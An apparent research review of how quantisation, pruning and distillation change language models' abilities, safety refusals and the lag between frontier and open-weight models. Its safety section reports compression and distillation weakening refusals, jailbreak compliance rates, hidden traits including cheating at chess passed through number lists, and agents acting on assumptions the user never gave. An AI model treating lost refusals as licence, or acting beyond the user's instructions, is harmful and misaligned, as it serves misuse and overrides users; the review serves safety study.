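Here a is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. N is the number of parameters, B the bits per weight, C the number of calibration texts and G the number of weights that share a scale. The left side measures shortfall, so a more negative β means removing bits does more damage.

| Task type | Example tests | Size exponent α, Qwen3 | Bits exponent β, Qwen3 | Bits exponent β, Llama-3 |
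|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | −0.315 | −0.964 | −1.596 |
| Application | MMLU, HellaSwag | −0.409 | −0.982 | −1.462 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, StrategyQA | −0.405 | −1.356 | −1.645 |

Based on the Qwen3 figures, a model with a rescaled accuracy of 70% at 4 bits would score about 61% on reasoning at 3 bits and about 64% on the other two types, a real but modest gap. The Llama-3 models also showed the largest effect on reasoning, but the uncertainty ranges of the three exponents overlap so much that this ranking could be chance. The reasoning tests were mostly short multiple-choice questions. Accuracy probably falls more on problems that need long solutions, since Liu and colleagues found losses up to four times as large on competition mathematics as on school mathematics.

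At 2 bits, models below 2 billion parameters failed at everything. In models of 4 billion or more, using small blocks and plenty of calibration text restored recall and application, but no setting restored reasoning.

Halving the number of parameters in the Qwen3 family raises the shortfall by 24% on recall and by 32 to 33% on the other types, so the size exponents do not support the idea that smaller models lose facts first. In Mistral's pruned models, however, recall suffered more. The shortfall of the 3-billion-parameter version was 2.3 times that of the 24-billion-parameter original on TriviaQA, but only 1.7 times on MMLU. The method of making a small model may matter as much as its size. Mistral retrained its models on far less text than Alibaba used for Qwen3, which may explain the difference, because they had fewer chances to relearn rare facts.

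### Long texts, languages and code

In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied quantisation and pruning to the same models, which makes the techniques easier to compare. Their benchmark covers 12 tasks and 15 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Quantisation generally preserved tool use better than pruning did, although the pruning method Wanda came close when it could delete weights anywhere. Compression also did more damage when models had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, than in plain text.

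On long texts, compressed models with more than 7 billion parameters completed code and learned from a few examples almost as well as they had before compression. Both compression techniques made models worse at retrieving a single fact hidden in a long document, and deleting the smallest weights was especially harmful. All the compressed models struggled beyond 32,000 tokens, but Dong and colleagues attribute that limit to the models' design and training.

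Less common languages have been studied less. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues reported in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) that quantisation reduced performance most in languages written in non-Latin scripts. Human raters also found much larger losses than automatic tests measured, so the usual benchmarks may understate the damage. The evidence on how expert pruning affects different languages is mixed.

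The tests of expert pruning showed that coding ability holds up well if the calibration data includes code. Those tests measure whether a model can complete a well-specified task, which is only part of what a model must do when working with a real user.

### Tool use over many steps

Jang and colleagues tested whether agents with 4-bit weights still work, using a benchmark in which the agent uses software tools, such as an account lookup, to help a simulated customer. They ran models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 families on retail and telecom tasks, with 456 attempts for each combination of model, task area and precision. No model showed a reliable change in final score between 16 and 4 bits in either task area. The agents' actions along the way were less reassuring, particularly those of Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks.

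| Measure | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of calls to tools the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed tool calls per attempt | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Attempts that used up the error allowance, out of 456 | 5 | 46 |

The benchmark allows ten failed calls, which usually gave the agent time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores allowing only two, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. Many real tasks allow fewer mistakes than the benchmark, because an agent can't undo a payment or a file deletion.

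The quantised agent made almost no new kinds of mistake. Nearly all the bad calls were to real tools that belonged to the customer, such as the one that switches airplane mode on the customer's phone, and the 16-bit agent had tried those tools too. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding overturns choices that were already close, and Dutta and colleagues explained changed test answers the same way. A prompt that listed the available tools after each failed call nearly eliminated the problem and raised the 4-bit score to 71.3%.

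Errors rose reliably in only two of the ten combinations, and by a large amount only in this one. The Qwen 3.6 models rarely called the wrong tools at 16 bits and did not get noticeably worse at 4 bits. No model showed a reliable loss at 8 bits. The result with a stricter allowance also comes from recalculating old records, so a new run under stricter rules might differ. The study is good evidence that a final score can hide damage, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that the damage is common.

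Dong and colleagues found larger losses in smaller models. Quantising to 4 bits lowered scores by only 1 to 3% on planning and individual tool calls, but by 10 to 15% on longer tasks such as simulated science experiments and text-based games. On some household and reasoning tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model lost up to half its score, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing. Jang and colleagues mostly tested models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, so the two studies are compatible.

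*SteerDistill* (2026), which proposes a way to quantise agents, includes case studies of such tasks going wrong in ways that a question-and-answer benchmark would not detect. Some agents requested train tickets for a route they had assumed, or removed a stock from a watchlist before the user had named it. Others left files empty or wrote the contents to the wrong file.

### Do students learn skill or style?

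In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued that distillation from a chatbot's answers mostly transfers its style. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output, and human raters liked the models' answers. More targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. The fine-tuned models sounded confident and organised but were not much more accurate, and the researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model.

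DeepSeek-R1's students are the strongest evidence that a student model can learn more than style. The 32-billion-parameter student solved most of the competition mathematics problems in its test, which it couldn't have done by imitating style alone. Its training differed from the 2023 experiments in several ways: it learned from worked reasoning rather than ordinary chat replies, DeepSeek had filtered the examples, and the base model was much stronger. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek's students improved at the kind of problem that filled their training data.

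It is harder to tell whether they also improved elsewhere. Dong and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter student with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on agent tasks, and the results were discouraging.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | R1's 7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, average accuracy | 70% | 43.6% |
| Planning a workflow, average F1 score | 44% | 20% |
| Planning puzzles, progress rate | 33% | 1% |

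A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, with less than half the parameters, made 23% progress on the planning puzzles. Dong and colleagues suggest that R1 had little training in tool use to pass on, and that a small student model can gain some abilities only by losing others.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from distillation, because DeepSeek built this student on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, which may already have been worse at using tools. The result still shows that a high mathematics score does not imply general ability. But students can learn to use tools. Muse Glimmer, whose training included on-policy distillation, outscored models of similar size on a tool-use test. A student's strengths depend heavily on what its teacher can do and which tasks the developer includes in training.

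### Finding a flaw in a whole codebase

Suppose a frontier model finds a security flaw by searching a whole codebase, and a small model can recognise the same flaw when shown only the function (a short block of code) that contains it. Whether the small model has the frontier model's capability depends on how it classifies all the other functions.

In a hypothetical example, a codebase has 20,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A small model flags the flawed function 80% of the time, but it also flags 2% of the sound ones, so a scan of the whole codebase produces about 400 false alarms and usually one real finding. A stronger model that flags the flawed function equally often but flags only 0.1% of the sound ones produces about 20 false alarms. A test that shows each model only the flawed function would give them the same score.

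By the definition above, the small model retains the ability to recognise the flaw but not to find it. Whoever chose the function for the test had already done the search. Some flaws arise only when distant parts of a program interact, and a model that reads one function at a time would miss them.

The gap may close if the small model is paired with software that tries to trigger each suspected flaw. Scanning 20,000 functions with a small model is cheap, and the software could discard many of the false alarms. Together they might find flaws that the model could not find alone. A fair test would give both models the whole codebase, the same tools and the same budget, and would count false alarms as well as flaws found.

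*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) shows how much the set-up can matter even for uncompressed models. The best models completed roughly 50% of its programming tasks when they received full instructions at the start, but only 25 to 27% of the same tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually.

### Typical losses

The ratings below reflect how many models and methods researchers have tested and how well the comparisons isolate the effect of compression.

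| Ability | Technique | Typical loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test answers | 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation | Usually under 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers change | Strong |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4-bit weights | Up to about 2 points | Strong |
| Multi-step reasoning | 3-bit weights | 3 to 11 points, more on hard problems | Strong |
| Multi-step reasoning | 2-bit weights with GPTQ | Near-total failure | Moderate: one method |
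| Recall of facts | Pruning to an eighth of the size, then retraining | 20 points on TriviaQA | Weak: one model family |
| Retrieval from long texts | Quantisation or pruning | Some loss, severe when pruning deletes the smallest weights | Moderate: one study |
| Less common languages | Quantisation or expert pruning | Varies by language and calibration data | Weak: few studies, mixed results |
| Writing code | Removing up to half the experts | About 2 points or less if calibration includes code | Moderate: few models |
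| Tool use, mostly models of 26 to 35 billion parameters | 4-bit weights | No clear change in final score, sometimes more failed calls | Moderate: one benchmark |
| Long interactive tasks, models of about 7 billion parameters | 4-bit weights | 10 to 15% | Moderate: one study |
| Tool use by a student trained on mathematics and reasoning | Distillation from R1 | 26 points | Weak: base models differ |

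## What happens to safety training

Compression can preserve a model's knowledge of chemistry but weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous chemistry questions. Someone who tests the compressed model only for its abilities would not notice this change.

### Refusals, conduct and outside safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Training also shapes how a model answers, including whether it is honest, treats groups of people fairly and protects private information. A company may also run filters outside the model to screen prompts and answers, and may check who holds an account.

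The filters and account checks run on the company's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model lacks them, whether each weight has 16 bits or 4. Anyone who runs the copy can also get around its trained refusals, as *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out. That report comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

A model that can identify what is safe may still comply with harmful requests. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version altered to remove its refusals. Human raters judged 90.6% of the original's answers to difficult questions safe, but only 58.7% of the altered version's. Both versions scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice test about safety, so such a test cannot show whether refusals have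 survived compression.

### Quantised and pruned models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including stereotyping and privacy, in compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna models. At 4 bits, trustworthiness stayed close to that of the original models, and moderate quantisation sometimes even improved ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell significantly. Pruning did worse than 4-bit quantisation, and removing half the weights caused significant damage. The team did not retrain the pruned models, so the pruning result does not cover methods that do, such as Minitron.

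Later studies also found damage at very low precision, but their results at 4 bits are less reassuring. Kharinaev and colleagues quantised two models with four methods and asked them 1,067 difficult questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model classified as safe. Its classifications matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

| Weights | Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
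|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit | AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit | QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit | QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit | QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| 2-bit | AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Human raters judged 90.6% of Llama's answers safe at 16 bits, 90.8% with 4-bit QUIK and 78.8% with 2-bit QUIP#. About half of the drop at 2 bits came from unsafe answers, and most of the rest came from gibberish and repetition.

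Quantised models can also refuse fewer harmful requests even when their answer quality barely drops or improves. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine quantised versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2 points or improved. In the worst case, a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points and the quality score rose by 8.

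Seven of those nine versions used AWQ or GPTQ. Based on labels from Kadadekar's main judge, a language model, AWQ changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format, changed them by at most 2.7. Relabelling a large sample with a second language model confirmed all nine cases, but no human raters checked them.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) conflicts with Kadadekar's results for Llama-3.2-3B. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, the model complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% after simple 4-bit rounding. Kaya's GPTQ version complied about 5 points less often than the original, and the AWQ version complied about as often. Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ versions refused 21 and 23 points less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts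 and different quantization software, either of which could explain the conflict.

Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so its lower compliance does not mean that rounding made it better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B complied more after rounding in a different test, in which Kaya started a compliant reply for the model. The share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 4 bits.

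To investigate these shifts, Kaya changed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in random patterns. Across six random versions of each model, the average change in behaviour was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding errors up or down scaled the change in behaviour roughly in proportion. With errors half the real size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions on ordinary text had barely changed.

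Changes in refusals therefore seem to depend on the errors a compression method makes in a particular model, which would explain why studies of "4-bit models" disagree. Kaya tested only three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Kaya was also the only human rater.

Rounding the key-value cache can damage refusals too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals began to fail at 6 bits in a Qwen model, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits in Llama and Gemma models. At 6 bits, the Qwen model's score on a standard test of following ordinary instructions also fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so its refusals failed as part of a general breakdown that an ability test would have caught.

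There is less recent evidence on bias and truthfulness. According to a review by Kharinaev and colleagues, Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that social biases in Qwen chat models largely persisted after quantisation, while truthfulness fell significantly at 2 bits with GPTQ. Kadadekar paired quality scores with measures of refusal, truthfulness and bias. In each of the 36 pairings, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so quality scores are a poor guide to any of these measures.

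Compression can undo some safety modifications made to the original model, but developers can repair at least some of the damage. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* describes a method that made quantised models about as safe as their originals.

### Why a student may not learn to refuse

A developer might train a student model by sending a teacher model mathematics and programming problems and keeping only the correct solutions. The teacher is unlikely to refuse such problems, and the filter would discard any refusal as a wrong answer. The student therefore trains on many thousands of answers and no refusals. If it initially refused harmful requests, this training can make it less likely to do so.

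DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training, using a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no such training for the smaller models distilled from R1. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), one of these distilled models did worse on every safety test than the model it was built from.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covers the whole series of distilled models and also finds that distillation made them less safe. Further safety training reversed this decline without notably harming reasoning.

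Some of the students' unsafe behavior may come from the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, so a student that copied it faithfully would do the same. These studies show that the students became less safe than the models they started from, but they don't show how much of the teacher's safety training the students failed to acquire.

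Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, though it also says more cautiously that they are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It published no measurements of the models' refusals with the claim. Distillation could plausibly fail to carry over safeguards, but a developer can add safety training afterwards, whether or not it had permission to distil.

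CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, are only indirect evidence about the claim, because Z.ai is not one of the three companies Anthropic accused. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a software flaw but whose instructions were not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than US models.

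CAISI tested the US models with the external filters that public users get, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so some of the gap may come from the filters rather than from trained refusals. The results still show that a Chinese open-weight model can have substantial refusals of its own, so testing each model is better than assuming it lacks safeguards.

### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a trait that never appears in its training text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction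 about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different starting models.

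They also offered a theoretical reason for this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it: if teacher and student start with the same weights, and certain other conditions hold, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is the sum of each weight times its input. A number prompt has inputs of 1 and 1, and a question about cats has inputs of 1 and 0. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1, so its output rises by 0.4 on the number prompt and 0.3 on the cat question. The student starts from the original weights and trains only on the number prompt. Both inputs are 1, so changing either weight has the same effect on the output, and a small training step raises both weights by the same amount, say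 0.04. This raises the student's output on the cat question by 0.04, although it never trained on that question.

For small changes and squared error, the general argument takes one line. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and J the matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. The student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

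which cannot be negative. This covers the weights as a whole, so a particular trait may still fail to transfer. It also relies on the shared start, because in a different model the same weight may do a different job.

Later experiments show that a shared start makes a large difference, though it is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models on number lists and compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the median gain in those cases.

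| Teacher and student | Stronger than every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds much weaker transfer between different models.

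The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. With the best add-on size, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training, but in only 12.9% when it used none, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 and report that it disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect cannot be due to LoRA alone.

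Preferences passed more easily between different models when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student generates. Transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the training signal included the probabilities the teacher gave to animal words, and removing those words sharply reduced transfer, so much of the effect is less hidden than it first appears.

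Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends them to learned abilities and to cheating in a chess game, which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model picked up from number lists. When a company distils one version of its own model into another, filtering the text may therefore not remove every unwanted trait. Subliminal learning is also an unreliable way to pass on safety training. The effect is strong when teacher and student start from the same model, but DeepSeek's students started from Qwen and Llama models.

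### Using distillation to remove an ability

Distilling a model into a new one can also leave out an ability that a developer wants to remove. The usual approach, unlearning, fine-tunes a finished model until it no longer shows the ability, but the ability often remains in the weights, and a little further training brings it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The two models then behaved almost identically, but when both were trained on Korean text, the one that had previously learned Korean picked it up much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

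The method also works with a teacher that once had the ability. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in a model, then distilled it into a new model of the same size with random weights. The student retained the teacher's English but learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model relearned it. The student's starting weights contain no Korean to recover, and the teacher's outputs show little of it.

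Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β the scale of the noise. A larger α makes the ability harder to recover but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

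Results on a more realistic task were weaker. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. Their method made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. The drop may be because the team distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model. Suppressing an ability in the teacher first would add little to the cost for a developer who already plans to distil a smaller model.

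### What tests of the original can establish

A developer who has tested only the original can expect an 8-bit version to refuse at about the same rate. Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.6 points at 8 bits, and Kaya found no reliable change. Individual answers are less predictable. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and barely affected the overall rate.

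A developer can't infer a 4-bit model's refusal rate from the original model's rate, the number of bits or a good score on ability tests. A safety test of one 4-bit version doesn't show how another version of the same model will behave, so each version needs to be compared with the original on both harmful and harmless prompts. A developer can do this for the versions it publishes, but not for every version that other people make from an open-weight model.

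Evidence that the original model cannot do something dangerous is more likely to hold for a compressed copy than evidence that it refuses to. Quantisation and pruning rarely add abilities, so a copy made by these methods alone is unlikely to do anything the original could not do with its refusals removed. If the original refused during the test, or an outside filter blocked its answers, the developer has not measured what a copy could do.

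A developer can infer even less about a distilled student from tests of its teacher. The student's refusals depend on its starting model, the examples it learned from and any later safety training, and it can outperform the teacher on some tasks, so the developer has to test it as a new model.

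## How soon frontier performance reaches cheaper machines

By most estimates, an open-weight model matches a frontier model about four to eight months after the frontier model's release, and a model that fits on one consumer graphics card matches it after six to twelve. People often confuse these two lags. On the same test, the consumer-card lag can't be shorter, because it ends only when a model small enough for a single gaming card catches up, while the open-weight lag ends when any open-weight model does, whatever machine it needs. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), about 70 times what such a card can hold.

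### The consumer-card lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the consumer-card lag by first calculating how large a model fits in a card's memory. It set aside about 7.1 GB of the RTX 5090's 32 GB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token text and 2.1 GB for other software, which leaves 22.8 GB for weights. A 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the card can hold roughly 42 billion parameters, which Epoch rounded to 40 billion. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, Epoch used a limit of 28 billion.

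Epoch then fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models under the limit over time, and another to those of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average number of months between the two lines. The table gives this lag for four measures, along with the nearly matching scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 and OpenAI's o1.

| Measure | Average lag, months | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) |
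|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 | 71 | 75 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 | 81 | 84 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 | 53 | 52 |
| LM Arena (users' votes) | 12.4 | 1,382 | 1,398 |

The Qwen model came out almost eight months after o1 and roughly matched it, scoring one point higher on the combined index and slightly lower on the other measures. It was still behind the frontier of July 2025, where xAI's Grok 4 scored 68 on the same index.

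The four lags are not independent, because the combined index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

The 40-billion limit depends on how much text the model has to keep in memory. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens. Epoch estimates that the cache for this would take about 16 GB, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. But Epoch's allowance is larger than models with a compact cache need. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needs only about 0.5 GB for 8,000 tokens at 8 bits.

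### The open-weight lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, counting those of any size, had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap sometimes closed completely, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

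In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method to measure how far open-weight models lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent day on which the top model overall was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

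Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro's release, so its lag was five months. This is shorter than the gap of more than eight months between the releases of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 because GPT-5 stayed near the top for the first three of those months. Under the looser rule, Kimi K2.6 may also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the lag even shorter.

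The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the two estimates come from different methods and 4 months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists Epoch's work on the subject, has no consumer-card estimate newer than August 2025. The 2026 index scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so by the stricter rule the lag was at least ten months. That is near the top of Epoch's earlier range, but it comes from one model with a wide margin of error.

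### Why estimates disagree

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and put it about 8 months behind the US frontier. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

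The gap was small on some well-known public tests and much larger elsewhere.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
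| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests.

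Two other studies covered general-purpose models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used four agent benchmarks. Comparing results for the same model removes one source of disagreement.

| Model | Basis of comparison | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report | About 2 |
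| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, network attack | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues, agent benchmarks | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Just under 7 |

For each model, the measured lag varies by a factor of two or more depending on the test. This is probably partly because developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

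Faulty hosting could inflate the private figure. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to store data. If a host has set up the model badly or compressed it too far, the evaluator may mistake the resulting drop in score for a gap in ability. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

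Some of these figures come from organizations with a stake in the results. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks that put its model two months behind. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and when it announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it warned of possible risks to US national security. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its estimate is harder to dismiss than DeepSeek's.

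CAISI also compared American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar lag for Chinese models, averaging 7 months since 2023. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, but an American open-weight model would shorten only the lag between open and closed models.

The lag is about four months on public benchmarks, but seven or eight months is a better estimate for unfamiliar or long tasks. In September 2026, Epoch found a lag of about 7 months on a new test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, and in October it found a lag of 6 to 7 months on its index of cyber ability.

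### Smaller models and falling prices

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much ability developers fit into each parameter. It defines a model's density as the size a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers found that the highest density doubles every three to four months, which would mean that the size needed for a fixed score shrinks by a factor of 8 to 16 each year.

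Better data, longer training, improved architecture and distillation all raise density, and so does tuning a model to the tests. Quantising a model to 4 bits does not raise its density, because the number of parameters stays the same.

Comparing just two models can suggest even faster progress. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 matched that version on GPQA Diamond and LM Arena with 27 billion parameters, or 67 times fewer. OpenAI had not designed GPT-4 to be small, so much of the drop may reflect different priorities.

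Prices are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch's original analysis estimated that prices fell by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, reports a smaller and steadier fall of 5 to 10 times a year in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

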